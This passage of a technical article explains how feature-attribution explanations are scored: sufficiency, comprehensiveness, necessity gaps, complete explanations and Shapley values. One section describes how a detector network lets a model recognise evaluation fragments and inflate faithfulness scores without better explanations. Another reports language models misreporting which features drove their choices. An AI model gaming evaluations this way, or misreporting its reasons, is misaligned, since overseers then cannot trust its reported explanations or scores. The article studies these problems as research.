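where $x \setminus r$ is the text without the highlighted words. Good highlighting has a low sufficiency score, because the highlighted words alone preserve the confidence, and a high comprehensiveness score, because deleting them lowers it. (Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, so that higher is better.) For methods that rank all words, DeYoung and colleagues average each score over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%.

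The same formulas work for applicant A if the removed features are replaced with fair coin flips instead of being deleted. Highlighting savings gives a sufficiency score of 1 − 3/4 = 1/4 and a comprehensiveness score of 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Both of A's minimal sufficient subsets have the ideal sufficiency score of 0, but comprehensiveness ranks savings and income (1/2) above savings and employment (1/4), even though both explanations are correct.

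DeYoung and colleagues tested LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for many altered copies of an input, on film reviews. It scored 0.09 for sufficiency and 0.19 for comprehensiveness, while a random ranking of words scored 0.33 and 0.06. Rankings by attention, the weights the network assigns to words, agreed better with the evidence people had marked but scored lower than LIME for comprehensiveness, at 0.13. Highlighting that looks right to people is therefore not always the highlighting that affects the model most. DeYoung and colleagues said that how to measure faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what influenced the prediction, was an open question, and they did not claim that their scores were the best measures of it.

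Both scores depend on how the model responds to incomplete texts, so the objection about unfamiliar inputs applies to them too. To address this, Hase and colleagues added a second copy of each training text with 50% to 95% of its words removed at random. Accuracy on full texts fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, while accuracy on incomplete texts rose by up to 22.9 points.

Explanation scores were often worse for the retrained models. Hase and colleagues measured the scores for several methods, including a random search that tries many sets of words and keeps the best. On a dataset of yes/no questions, the search's comprehensiveness score fell from 0.56 to 0.32. In the sentence task, its sufficiency score worsened from −0.02 to 0.15. With ordinary models, the search had benefited from unfamiliar fragments that happened to push confidence close to 0 or 1. Hase and colleagues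 still recommend the retrained models, because a better score is no advantage if it comes from such accidents.

### Raising the scores without better explanations

Hsia and colleagues showed that a model can get almost perfect scores without changing its explanations. They put a second network in front of a text classifier to detect whether an input is a full text, only the highlighted words, or the text without them. Full texts go to the original classifier. The system outputs full confidence in the original prediction when it receives only the highlighted words, and zero confidence when it receives the text without them.

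On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness score of attention-based highlighting from 0.18 to 0.89 and that of LIME from 0.38 to 0.82. It also raised the score of randomly highlighted words from 0.01 to 0.65, higher than any real method scored without the trick. The system's performance on full reviews stayed the same, and the highlighted words typically did too.

Two systems can behave alike on every text a user is likely to submit and still get very different scores. A researcher who adjusts a model to improve its scores might therefore end up changing only its behaviour on text fragments.

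One proposed remedy, EVAL-X, tests the highlighted words on a separate model trained on randomly masked texts, so fragments resemble its training data. Hsia and colleagues found that highlighting that merely encodes the prediction, as in the punctuation example, could still get optimal scores on this test. Training on masked texts doesn't prevent the selection of words from giving away the answer.

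### Use and repairs since 2025

The scores remain in use. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) describes them as widely adopted, and *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) includes both among its chosen measures, which it calls "reliable and effective".

Several recent changes make comparisons fairer without addressing unfamiliar inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts how often the prediction changes instead of measuring confidence, and alters the same number of distinct tokens for every type of explanation. *Noiser* (2025) uses "soft" versions of the scores, which Zhao and Aletras introduced in 2023. The soft versions randomly mask parts of each word's internal representation in proportion to the word's importance, instead of removing or keeping whole words. This takes the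 whole ranking into account, but an ordinary model never saw partly masked words in training.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an explanation faithful only if its scores predict what happens when the input changes and training has prepared the model for the changed inputs. Methods that remove features from an ordinary model fail the second condition. The approach of Hase and colleagues is designed to meet that condition, but developers have to train the model differently to use it, so it can't help an auditor who has to explain a finished model.

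*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts the two scores to language models that write text. It checks how much of the original output remains when the model receives only the selected sentences, and when it receives everything except them. The second test was less revealing for every method, because a model can produce plausible text from what it memorized in training. Deleting a sentence may therefore change little, even if the model used it.

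In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested several measures of faithfulness. They edited models to create pairs of explanations, one faithful and one not, and checked whether the measures could tell them apart. Each measure often failed to beat a random baseline. The explanations were written in sentences, so the result doesn't directly apply to faithfulness scores for highlighted words.

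## The trade-off between sufficient, necessary and small

Suppose a brain scan shows three haemorrhages, and any one of them is enough for a classifier to report bleeding. A search for a small sufficient set can stop at one haemorrhage. That set is not necessary, because masking it leaves the other two visible and the classifier still reports bleeding. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, by Bharti, Yi and Sulam, scores each set of features on both sufficiency and necessity and studies how the best set changes when one counts for more than the other.

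### Two gaps and a weight

The sufficiency gap is the distance between the model's actual output and the restricted prediction when only the features in *S* keep their values. The necessity gap is the distance between the model's average output and the restricted prediction once *S* has been removed:

sufficiency gap = $|f(x) - f_S(x)|$,

necessity gap = $|f_{\bar S}(x) - f_\emptyset(x)|$.

A small gap is good for both sufficiency and necessity. Bharti, Yi and Sulam call a set epsilon-sufficient if its sufficiency gap is at most epsilon, and a set is epsilon-necessary if its necessity gap is at most epsilon. For applicant A, the actual output is 1 and the average output under fair coins is 1/2.

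| Set | Sufficiency gap | Necessity gap |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1: self-employed | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2: high savings | 1/4 | 0 |
| 3: high income | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 1, 2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1, 3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 |

Savings alone are necessary but not sufficient. Self-employment and savings together are sufficient but not necessary, because A's high income remains and still leads to approval three times out of four. Savings and income are the only pair with no gap on either test.

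Yet the program never read A's income. It checks employment first and then, for a self-employed applicant, savings, so for A it used only {1, 2}. Another program could compare savings with income, approve if both are high, reject if both are low, and check employment only if they differ. It would make the same decision as the loan model for all eight applicants, but for A it would use only {2, 3}. The gaps depend only on a model's outputs, so they are the same for both programs and can't be used to tell which one the lender runs.

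The pair {1, 3} can flip the decision, but its necessity gap is 1/4, because only one of the four combinations of employment and income leads to rejection.

To combine the tests, Bharti, Yi and Sulam choose a weight α between 0 and 1 and look for the set of at most τ features that minimizes

α × sufficiency gap + (1 − α) × necessity gap.

With α = 1, only sufficiency counts, and with α = 0, only necessity. If the total is ε, the sufficiency gap is at most ε/α and the necessity gap at most ε/(1 − α), because neither term can exceed the total. These limits can be weak. With α = 0.9 and a total of 0.05, the sufficiency gap is at most 0.056, but the necessity gap could be as large as 0.5, which is the largest possible gap for a yes/no model with an average output of 1/2. (With equal weights, a small total also guarantees a minimum Shapley value for the set as a whole.)

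### An applicant for whom the weight matters

For A, if the limit is two features, {2, 3} has the lowest total for every weight α strictly between 0 and 1. The employee with low savings and a high income, (0, 0, 1), is a harder case and has only one minimal sufficient subset, {1, 3}.

| Set, for applicant (0, 0, 1) | Sufficiency gap | Necessity gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3: high income | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1, 3: employee, high income | 0 | 1/4 |
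| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 |

With a limit of two features, income alone has the lowest total when α is between 0 and 1/2, and employment and income together do when α is above 1/2. Only the whole application reduces both gaps to zero, so no explanation of this decision is sufficient, necessary and small at once.

The pair {1, 3} fails the necessity test because removing it lowers the chance of approval below the average. Only the applicant's low savings remain, and the model approves one in four applicants with low savings, compared with one in two overall. The necessity gap counts a result below the average as a failure, just like a result above it. But the fall below the average suggests that the approval depended on the pair, because without it rejection is more likely than for an unknown applicant.

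*Beyond Sufficiency* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which explains classifiers of time series such as heart recordings, avoids this problem with a different measure. The measure combines Pearl's two notions into one probability, that the decision stays the same when the features outside the set are replaced and changes when those in the set are replaced. If all replacement values are independent, this is the product of the two separate probabilities. For (0, 0, 1), keeping the pair {1, 3} always preserves the approval and replacing it leads to rejection 3/4 of the time, so the pair scores 3/4. The whole application scores 1/2, and income alone scores 3/8. For A, {2, 3} scores 1/2 and {1, 2} scores 1/4, so the measure also ranks savings and income higher there.

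Searching for the set with the highest joint probability would take too much computation for long recordings, so Ma and colleagues split the task into two steps. They first train a mask that keeps enough of the recording to preserve the prediction. They then change one underlying factor at a time, using a learned model of how the signals depend on one another, and shrink the parts of the mask whose factors have little effect on the classifier's confidence.

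### When sufficient and necessary sets must overlap

A sufficient set and a necessary set can differ, but under one extra condition they must share a feature. Call a set super-sufficient if it is epsilon-sufficient and stays so whatever features are added to it. Let *S* be super-sufficient and *N* epsilon-necessary, and suppose they have no feature in common. Then all of *S* remains when *N* is removed, which has two consequences:

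- because *S* is super-sufficient, the restricted prediction without *N* is within ε of the actual output;
- because *N* is epsilon-necessary, the same prediction is within ε of the average output.

The actual output and the average output are therefore at most 2ε apart. This is impossible if ε is less than half the distance between them, so *S* and *N* overlap. For A the distance is 1/2, so the result applies to any ε below 1/4. The same argument works if *S* is only epsilon-sufficient but *N* is super-necessary, meaning it stays epsilon-necessary whatever features are added.

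If neither condition holds, a sufficient set and a necessary set may share no features. This happens with the loan software from the previous section, which enters "no" in every empty field. For applicant A, income alone is sufficient because (0, 0, 1) is approved. Savings alone are necessary because removing them gives (1, 0, 1), which is rejected like the empty application. Income is not super-sufficient, because adding self-employment to it gives (1, 0, 1) again, which is rejected. Savings are not super-necessary, because removing self-employment along with them gives (0, 0, 1), which is approved.

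Ma and colleagues give an example with the same structure. In a heart attack, one part of a heart recording typically rises above its normal level in the affected leads (ST elevation), while the opposite leads often show a matching dip. Either pattern alone preserves the classifier's diagnosis, but masking the rise changes it and masking the dip does not. The dip is then sufficient and the rise is necessary, although they are separate parts of the recording. If the dip guaranteed the diagnosis whatever the rest of the recording contained, masking the rise could not change the diagnosis, because the dip would still be there. The dip is therefore sufficient only in a weaker sense, such as preserving the diagnosis when the rest of the recording has average values, but not when the rest is real and only the rise is masked.

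If *S* is super-sufficient and *N* is super-necessary, their union is both sufficient and necessary, because *S* stays sufficient and *N* stays necessary when features are added. The sets overlap, so the union is smaller than the sum of their sizes. Both conditions matter. For A under fair coins, {1, 2} is super-sufficient and {2} is epsilon-necessary with a gap of 0, but their union is {1, 2}, which has a necessity gap of 1/4. Savings are not super-necessary because A's income counts in favour of approval again once self-employment is also removed.

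The union may also be larger than it needs to be. The union of {1, 2} and the super-necessary pair {2, 3} is the whole application, although {2, 3} passes both tests by itself.

### How the chosen set shifts

Bharti, Yi and Sulam tested the effect of the weight α on two models with ten features each: a linear model of artificial data, and a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) that predicted from census data whether a Californian earned more than $50,000 a year, with about 81% accuracy. For 100 new inputs per model, they found the best set of at most three, six or nine features, drawing replacement values from inputs that matched on the features held fixed. They then counted the additions and removals needed to turn the purely necessary set (α = 0) into the set for each higher α.

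With a limit of three features, the sets moved steadily away from the purely necessary set as α rose. With a limit of six, they changed quickly as soon as sufficiency had any weight and more slowly after that. With a limit of nine, the linear model's sets barely changed until α passed 0.8 and then changed sharply, while the forest's sets changed steadily.

The auditor's choice of α and the size limit therefore partly determines the explanation. But the set can change a lot without a large change in the gaps. For A with a limit of two features, {2} and {2, 3} are equally good at α = 0, and any positive weight on sufficiency makes {2, 3} the single best set. Such ties or near-ties could account for some of the quick early change at the limit of six.

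### One haemorrhage or all of them

Testing every set of pixels in an image is infeasible. For brain scans, Bharti, Yi and Sulam gave each pixel a number between 0 and 1, its probability of being kept, and adjusted these numbers over 1,000 steps to reduce the weighted sum of the gaps plus penalties for large masks and ragged ones. They replaced each removed pixel with its average value across the training scans. The classifier was a ResNet18 network trained on a public collection of 752,803 scans, and the comparison used 20 scans in which the classifier had detected bleeding.

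In the example scans, the sufficient masks (α = 1) marked one or two haemorrhages but never all of them. The necessary masks (α = 0) covered at least part of every haemorrhage, and sometimes covered them all completely. In one patient with bleeding in both frontal lobes, the sufficient mask marked only the left one, while the necessary mask marked both. The masks for α = 0.5 were nearly identical to the necessary ones. The result about unions predicts this when the sufficient set lies inside the necessary one, as it roughly did here.

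For that patient, masking all the bleeding lowered the classifier's output to about 0.64, which is also its output for the average scan. The mask is therefore necessary as Bharti, Yi and Sulam define it, but with a cut-off of one half the classifier would still predict a haemorrhage. An epsilon-necessary set doesn't have to change the decision when the average output is on the same side of the cut-off, so a doctor would be wrong to read "necessary" as "without these regions, the answer would have been no".

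Bharti, Yi and Sulam also tested several methods that score every pixel, including Integrated Gradients, Guided GradCAM, and two based on Shapley values, GradientSHAP and h-Shap. They turned the scores into sets by keeping all pixels above a threshold. At low thresholds, many of these methods produced sufficient sets, but none produced necessary ones. Above a threshold of 0.1, only the masks trained for sufficiency, alone or together with necessity, were still small and sufficient.

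Necessity is harder to achieve because the evidence is redundant. A sufficient set needs only one haemorrhage, so a method that scores the most obvious one highly will pass, but a necessary set has to include every haemorrhage that the classifier could use instead. The comparison favours the new masks, because Bharti, Yi and Sulam trained them to minimize the same gaps that they used for scoring, while the other methods were designed for different aims. Its main finding is that the features those methods score highly may not include everything the decision depended on.

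### A smile without the mouth

The second image experiment used a classifier that detects smiles in celebrity photographs with about 94% accuracy. Bharti, Yi and Sulam trained one network to produce sufficient masks and another to produce necessary masks, instead of optimizing a mask for each photograph. They tested both networks on 100 smiling faces that the classifier had labeled correctly.

The sufficient masks included only the smiling mouth, while the necessary masks also included other features, mainly the dimples and eyes. To show the difference, Bharti, Yi and Sulam used an image generator to fill in the missing parts of a face. When they removed only the mouth, the generator consistently produced a smile, and the classifier detected it. When they also removed the dimples and eyes, half the generated faces had no smile.

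The result of this demonstration depends partly on which facial features tend to occur together. The generator draws a smiling mouth because smiling eyes usually go with one, just as a high income suggested high savings in the correlated version of the loan example. A classifier that used only the mouth would give the same result. But during training, Bharti, Yi and Sulam replaced the removed pixels with average values, so the necessary masks may also reflect a real effect of the eyes and dimples on the classifier.

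The necessary masks were more sufficient than the sufficient masks. Bharti, Yi and Sulam attribute this to size, since the necessary masks were larger on average and also contained the smile. But the penalty on size was ten times heavier for the network that produced the sufficient masks, so part of the difference in size comes from the settings. The brain-scan masks all had the same penalties, which makes that comparison fairer. As with the scans, most of the established methods found sufficient sets but not necessary ones.

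### Complete explanations of photographs

A stricter approach is to find a complete explanation, which is a minimal set of features that yields the decision on its own and changes the decision when masked. For applicant A, when the software enters "no" in empty fields, {2, 3} is the only complete explanation. On its own it gives (0, 1, 1), an approval, and masking it gives (1, 0, 0), a rejection. The pair {1, 2} also leads to approval on its own, but masking it gives (0, 0, 1), an employee with a high income, whom the model still approves.

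*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) presents ReX, a tool that explains image classifiers from their outputs alone. ReX can search for approximate complete explanations with a greedy method. It ranks the pixels by responsibility, an estimate of how much each one influences the classification. It then goes down the ranking, adding each pixel to a blank image and blanking it in a copy of the original. The search stops when the classifier gives the filled-in image the original label with enough confidence and no longer gives that label to the blanked copy.

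The result depends on the ranking. If a search ranked A's features as savings, income, employment, it would add savings and then income, and stop with {2, 3}. If it ranked employment above income, it would reach {1, 2} after two steps, find that the blanked copy still leads to approval, and add income too. It would then return all three features, because it never checks whether one of them can be dropped.

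In tests with three networks and three collections of photographs, including about 4,000 from ImageNet, ReX's sufficient sets contained about 4% of an image's pixels on average. When the same search used a ranking from LIME, the figure was about 14%. With Grad-CAM, a method that reads a network's internal layers, it was about 5% for one network and 61% for another. For two of the networks, ReX took about six seconds per image to find all the kinds of set, far less than the exact methods take. But it offers no guarantee for any replacement other than a blank, and a photograph that is 96% blank is as unlike the images a network was trained on as the fragments in the previous section.

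A complete explanation gives the right label but not always the original confidence, so ReX can add adjustment pixels until the confidence matches to four decimal places. ReX adds pixels with high responsibility first if the confidence is too low, and pixels with little or no responsibility if it is too high. Matching the original confidence took about 53% of the image on average with ReX's ranking, 54% with LIME's and 59% with Grad-CAM's. A small patch can be enough for the label, but matching the exact confidence takes far more of the image, and a good ranking then gives almost no advantage.

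The classifier's label after masking can also be informative. In a photograph of a colobus monkey, blanking the complete explanation changed the label to "guenon", another kind of monkey. The pixels around the muzzle were necessary for "colobus" but not for "monkey". MobileNet wrongly labelled another photograph "ox", with a confidence of 0.29. Blanking the explanation changed that label to "moped", and the adjustment pixels alone gave "picket fence". These unrelated labels suggest that the network had little basis for "ox", which is consistent with its low original confidence.

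### What language models name as their reasons

People can ask a language model which features mattered most in its decision, but the answer usually doesn't specify whether those features were sufficient or necessary. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested such answers for both properties. They used eight systems from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, four of which were GPT-5.4 at different levels of reasoning effort. Each system chose one of 13 financial advisors for each of 100 invented clients and named the three of 18 client features that had most influenced the choice.

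To score necessity, Pawar and colleagues replaced one feature with a very different value and counted how often the choice changed in three runs. To score sufficiency, they kept one feature, marked the other 17 as unknown, and counted how often the choice stayed the same. They then ranked the three named features by each score. Across the eight systems, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 to 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. On a second task, in which the systems rated how risky a prompt was, the correlation was 0.38 to 0.87.

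Some of the disagreement may come from the tests themselves. Each score is based on at most three runs, so it can take very few values, and chance can easily reorder three features. In the advisor task, the necessity test also replaced values with their opposites, while the sufficiency test replaced them with "unknown". In the prompt task, where the rankings agreed better, both tests deleted text.

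The systems also left out features that scored higher than ones they named. This happened in about 58% of answers in the advisor task under either test, and in the prompt task in 26% of answers for necessity and 9% for sufficiency. More reasoning reduced GPT-5.4's omissions for sufficiency, from 76% of advisor answers without reasoning to 40% at the highest level, but didn't steadily improve the order of the features it named. An operator who uses these lists to decide what to monitor would need to run the relevant test separately.

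### Which kind to ask for

An applicant who wants to know which facts are enough to keep an approval needs a sufficient set, as does an engineer who wants to reproduce a failure. A sufficient set is the wrong kind of explanation for anyone who needs to find all the evidence, because it leaves out alternatives such as the second haemorrhage or A's other sufficient pair.

A rejected applicant who wants a different decision needs a contrastive set, as does an auditor testing whether the model relies on a protected feature. The set does not show how often changing its features changes the decision, and for A, changing the features in {1, 3} rarely does.

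An epsilon-necessary set suits a radiologist who wants to see every region that supports a diagnosis, because any region left out could keep the output away from its average. The set doesn't show whether one region would have been enough. Its meaning also depends on the average output, so a report should state that average and whether removing the set changes the decision.

A complete explanation is useful when someone wants a single set that is both sufficient and necessary and can accept a larger set, but it hides how the features work together. For example, one classifier might report bleeding if it finds any of three haemorrhages, and another only if it finds all three. For a scan with all three, the complete explanation for both classifiers is the set of all three haemorrhages. The sufficient sets differ, because any one haemorrhage is enough for the first classifier, while the second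 needs all three.

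## What a Shapley value measures and how it differs from a minimal subset

A sufficient or contrastive set either contains a feature or leaves it out, so it can't show that one of its members matters more than another. Shapley values instead give each feature a number, and these numbers add up to the gap between the model's output for one input and its average output. For applicant A, that gap is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

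Lloyd Shapley devised the method in the early 1950s for a problem in game theory: how to divide a group's earnings fairly among its players, given what each smaller group could have earned without the others. Researchers who explain models treat the features as players and the restricted prediction with a set of features held as that set's earnings.

### The formula and its axioms

Start with no features held, then hold them one at a time until all of them are at their actual values. Each feature changes the restricted prediction by some amount when its turn comes. Its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

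$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,[\,f_{S \cup \{i\}}(x) - f_S(x)\,]$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* features, and *S* contains the features that come before feature *i*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

Only this formula satisfies four axioms, which Watson and colleagues call efficiency, symmetry, sensitivity and linearity:

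- efficiency: the values add up to the difference between the actual output and the average output;
- symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same value;
- sensitivity: a feature that never changes the restricted prediction gets zero;
- linearity: if one model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its Shapley values are the sums of theirs.

SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations", is a family of methods and a popular software library that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. They justified using Shapley values with a slightly different list of properties. One of them, consistency, requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every set as before. Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the restricted prediction for every set of features, which takes too long when there are many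 features. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version of SHAP, therefore estimates the values from a sample of sets.

### The six orders for applicant A

Three features have only six orders, so applicant A's Shapley values are easy to compute by hand. When fair coins set the features not held fixed, the restricted prediction is 1/2 with no features held, with self-employment alone, or with self-employment and income; 3/4 with savings alone or income alone; and 1 with any other set.

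| Order | 1: self-employed | 2: high savings | 3: high income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 3, 1, 2 | −1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0 | 3/8 | 1/8 |

The three values add up to 1/2, as the efficiency axiom requires.

Self-employment gets zero even though it does change the restricted prediction. It adds 1/4 right after savings and takes away 1/4 right after income, so the two effects cancel in the average. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that A's employment had nothing to do with the decision, although it belongs to the minimal sufficient subset {1, 2}. (Researchers disagree about whether this makes such scores wrong.)

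The two minimal subsets, {1, 2} and {2, 3}, make employment and income look interchangeable, because each subset pairs savings with one of them. Their Shapley values differ, because knowing about A's high income makes approval more likely on average, while knowing about A's self-employment doesn't.

The scores also depend on what replaces the missing features. Suppose again that savings and income match for nine applicants out of ten. If the replacement values come from all applicants, A's scores stay at 0, 3/8 and 1/8. If they come only from applicants who match A on the features held fixed, savings scores 0.275 and income 0.225, because each is now good evidence of the other. Watson and colleagues attribute most of the variety among Shapley methods to this choice. Two tools can therefore report different Shapley values for the same decision without either being wrong.

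### An average of gains in sufficiency

If a model's output is 1 for the decision this input received and 0 otherwise, the restricted prediction is the probability that the decision stays the same when the features in *S* are held. This is exactly the probability that a delta-sufficient set must keep above delta. Watson and colleagues prove this equivalence and conclude that a Shapley value measures how much a feature adds, on average, to the sufficiency of a random set. (For a rejected applicant, rejections have to count as 1. If approvals count as 1 instead, all the signs reverse.)

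The average gives every set size the same total weight. Savings add 1/4 to the empty set, 1/2 to employment alone, 1/4 to income alone, and 1/2 to employment and income together. With weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, the average is 3/8.

The first gain measures what savings achieve alone, which relates to sufficiency. The last measures what is lost when only savings are missing from the complete application, which is closer to necessity. Each gain has a weight of 1/*n*. For A, the two make up two-thirds of the total weight. With the 20 features in a common version of the German credit data, they make up a tenth, and the remaining nine-tenths goes to what a feature adds to partly completed applications. A high Shapley value therefore doesn't guarantee that a feature does well on either test.

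Watson and colleagues argue for reporting the sufficient sets directly, since Shapley values only summarize them. They cite Kumar and colleagues (2020), who observed that there is no standard way to turn Shapley values into a statement about a model's behaviour, so developers rely on their own idea of what the values mean. A sufficient set translates directly into a definite statement, such as "these two features guarantee approval". But a single decision can have dozens of minimal sets, while it has at most one Shapley value per feature.

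### A set against everything else

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* links Shapley values to both the sufficiency gap and the necessity gap. Bharti, Yi and Sulam imagine a game with just two players. One is a set of features *S*, and the other is the set of all remaining features, $\bar S$. The payoff for holding a set is minus its sufficiency gap:

$v(S) = -|f(x) - f_S(x)|$.

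The payoff is 0 when all features are held. Two players can join in only two orders, so the Shapley value of *S* is

$\phi_S = \tfrac12\,|f(x) - f_{\bar S}(x)| + \tfrac12\,(\,|f(x) - f_\emptyset(x)| - |f(x) - f_S(x)|\,)$.

The first term is what *S* adds when it joins second, and the other term is what it adds when it joins first. By the triangle inequality, the direct distance between the actual and the average output is at most the distance by way of a third number, here the restricted prediction without *S*:

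$|f(x) - f_\emptyset(x)| \le |f(x) - f_{\bar S}(x)| + |f_{\bar S}(x) - f_\emptyset(x)|$.

The last term is the necessity gap of *S*. Rearranging the inequality and using it in the formula for $\phi_S$ gives

$\phi_S \ge |f(x) - f_\emptyset(x)| - \tfrac12\,(\text{sufficiency gap} + \text{necessity gap})$.

The distance on the right is fixed for a given input, so a set with smaller gaps has a higher lower bound on its Shapley value. For A, the pair {2, 3} has no gap of either kind, so the lower bound is 1/2, which is also the pair's exact Shapley value.

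The printed theorem gives the sufficiency gap a weight of α and the necessity gap a weight of 1 − α, with no restriction on α. The proof works only for α = 1/2, and applicant A is a counterexample to the general version. Savings alone have a sufficiency gap of 1/4, a necessity gap of 0 and a two-player value of 3/8. The theorem's lower bound on that value is also 3/8 when α = 1/2, but it rises to 7/16 when α = 1/4, which is above the actual value. The pair {1, 2} has a sufficiency gap of 0, a necessity gap of 1/4 and the same value of 3/8, which contradicts the theorem for every α above 1/2. The result is still useful for equal weights, which Bharti, Yi and Sulam use when they explain it.

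The bound applies to *S* as one player, not to the separate scores that SHAP would give its features. For applicant A, savings and income are worth 1/2 as a single player, and their separate scores of 3/8 and 1/8 also add up to 1/2. The two totals can differ when three or more features interact. Suppose a model approves only if three conditions hold, one for each of three features, and a missing value counts as "no". Each feature then has a Shapley value of 1/3, so the scores of any two add up to 2/3, but those two features get only 1/2 when treated as a single player.

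### Reviews where the scores and the subsets disagree

*The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia et al., 2020) compares Shapley values with minimal sufficient subsets on models written by hand. Because each model's rules are known, a reader can see what an explanation leaves out. Each model takes a review and returns a score between −1 (most negative) and 1 (most positive). The features are words, and a removed word counts as neutral, so a set of words is sufficient here if the score stays the same when every other word is removed. This condition is weaker than the exact definition.

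The film model returns 0.9 if the review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. The beer models find words about appearance, smell and taste, and attach each word of praise or criticism to the nearest of these. One model adds the three results and limits the total to the range −1 to 1. Another returns only the result for smell, and the third returns only the result for taste.

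| Review | Output | Shapley values | Minimal sufficient subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film: "The movie was good, it was actually nice." | 0.7 | nice 0.4, good 0.3 | {nice} |
| Film: "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good." | 0.9 | good 0.42, nice 0.37, very 0.12 | {very, good} |
| Beer, overall: amazing appearance, good smell, bad taste | 1 | amazing 0.52, good 0.40, bad −0.23, smell 0.15, appearance 0.12, taste 0.03 | {amazing, appearance} |
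| Beer, smell only: "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell." | −0.3 | smell −0.29, tastes 0.26, horrible −0.14, peculiar −0.13 | {peculiar, smell} |
| Beer, taste only: "Tastes good, refreshing." | 0.6 | tastes 0.4, good 0.1, refreshing 0.1 | {tastes, good} and {tastes, refreshing} |
| Beer, taste only: "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing." | 1 | tastes 0.58, first "amazing" 0.42, second "amazing" 0.08, smell −0.08 | {tastes, first "amazing"} and {tastes, second "amazing"} |

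In the first review, "nice" adds 0.7 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes after "good", which averages to 0.4. "Good" adds 0.6 if it comes first and nothing after "nice", which averages to 0.3. The score for "good" is above zero because the model also responds to that word, which would have produced 0.6 if "nice" had been missing. The subset {nice} leaves this out. The scores don't show that "nice" is enough, because a different model that added 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good" would give the same output and the same two scores but need both words.

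The second review is harder to explain with either method. The model returned 0.9 because of "very good", so the subset {very, good} describes what happened. The Shapley value of "nice" is about three times that of "very", although "nice" made no difference to the output. This is because "nice" is worth 0.7 on its own, while "very" is worth nothing without "good". The Shapley values are more informative for a reader who wants to know what the model would do with less of the review.

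In the beer review with three opinions, the good smell adds 0.6 and the bad taste subtracts 0.6, so they cancel and the total equals the 1 point for appearance. The minimal subset contains only "amazing" and "appearance", so it doesn't show that the model also took smell and taste into account. The subset is not super-sufficient, because adding back only "bad taste" lowers the output to 0.4. The Shapley values do include the other words, with opposite signs for "good" and "bad", but they don't show that the two opinions cancel exactly. They also make smell (0.15) look five times as important as taste (0.03), although the model treats all three aspects alike.

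Removing words sometimes creates the disagreement between Shapley values and the minimal subset. In the review that calls the taste horrible, the model returns the result for smell, which the review describes as "peculiar". Yet the score of "tastes" is twice as large in magnitude as that of "peculiar". When "tastes" is blank, "smell" becomes the nearest aspect to "horrible" and the output falls to −1, so restoring "tastes" looks like a large improvement. Camburu and colleagues replaced "horrible" with "amazing", which changed neither the description of the smell nor the output. The score of "peculiar" still went from −0.13 to −0.27, and that of "tastes" fell from 0.26 to 0.02. The minimal subset describes this decision better than the Shapley values do.

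Subsets can suffer from the same problem. In the last review, the second "amazing" describes the smell, so it had no part in the model's score for taste. But if both "smell" and the first "amazing" are blank, the second one attaches to "tastes", which makes {tastes, second "amazing"} look sufficient. The Shapley values separate the two occurrences clearly, with 0.42 for the first and 0.08 for the second. (Camburu and colleagues print an output of 0.6 for this review, but the rules of their model give 1, which is also the sum of the scores.)

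The review that calls the beer good and refreshing has two minimal subsets. The equal scores of 0.1 for the two words don't show whether the model needs both words or just one of them, and neither does a tool that reports only one subset. The method of Carter and colleagues can return several sufficient input subsets, but it would miss the second one here because it returns only subsets that share no features, and both of these contain "tastes".

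Camburu and colleagues trace the disagreement to the purpose of each method. Shapley values were meant to divide earnings fairly, so they credit a feature for what it could contribute to any group of features, including groups that leave out most of the actual input. A minimal subset contains only the features that are enough for the actual output. For example, the largest of the numbers 5, 4 and 0 is 5, and the first number is sufficient for that result. With missing numbers set to 0, the Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0, because the result would be 4 if the 5 were missing. Similarly, for the smaller of 1 and 3, Shapley values split the credit equally, while a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017 gives all of it to the 1. They called the choice between the two methods subjective.

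For other inputs, the two methods select the same features. If a film review contains only the word "good", both select it. Camburu and colleagues warn that this agreement can make comparisons misleading. Some earlier work tested both kinds of method on artificial data with known important features, but the data was of a type on which the methods agree. A reader could conclude from such tests that every decision has a single correct explanation and that the methods differ only in how often they find it.

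Camburu and colleagues suggest showing both explanations together. For the first film review, a reader would learn that "nice" was enough and that "good" would have helped if "nice" had been absent. For the beer review, the minimal subset shows that the appearance alone accounts for the output, and the Shapley values show that the model also used smell and taste, whose effects must have cancelled out. They expect the same effects in neural networks, which sometimes rely on simple combinations of words, but all their examples are hand-written rules.

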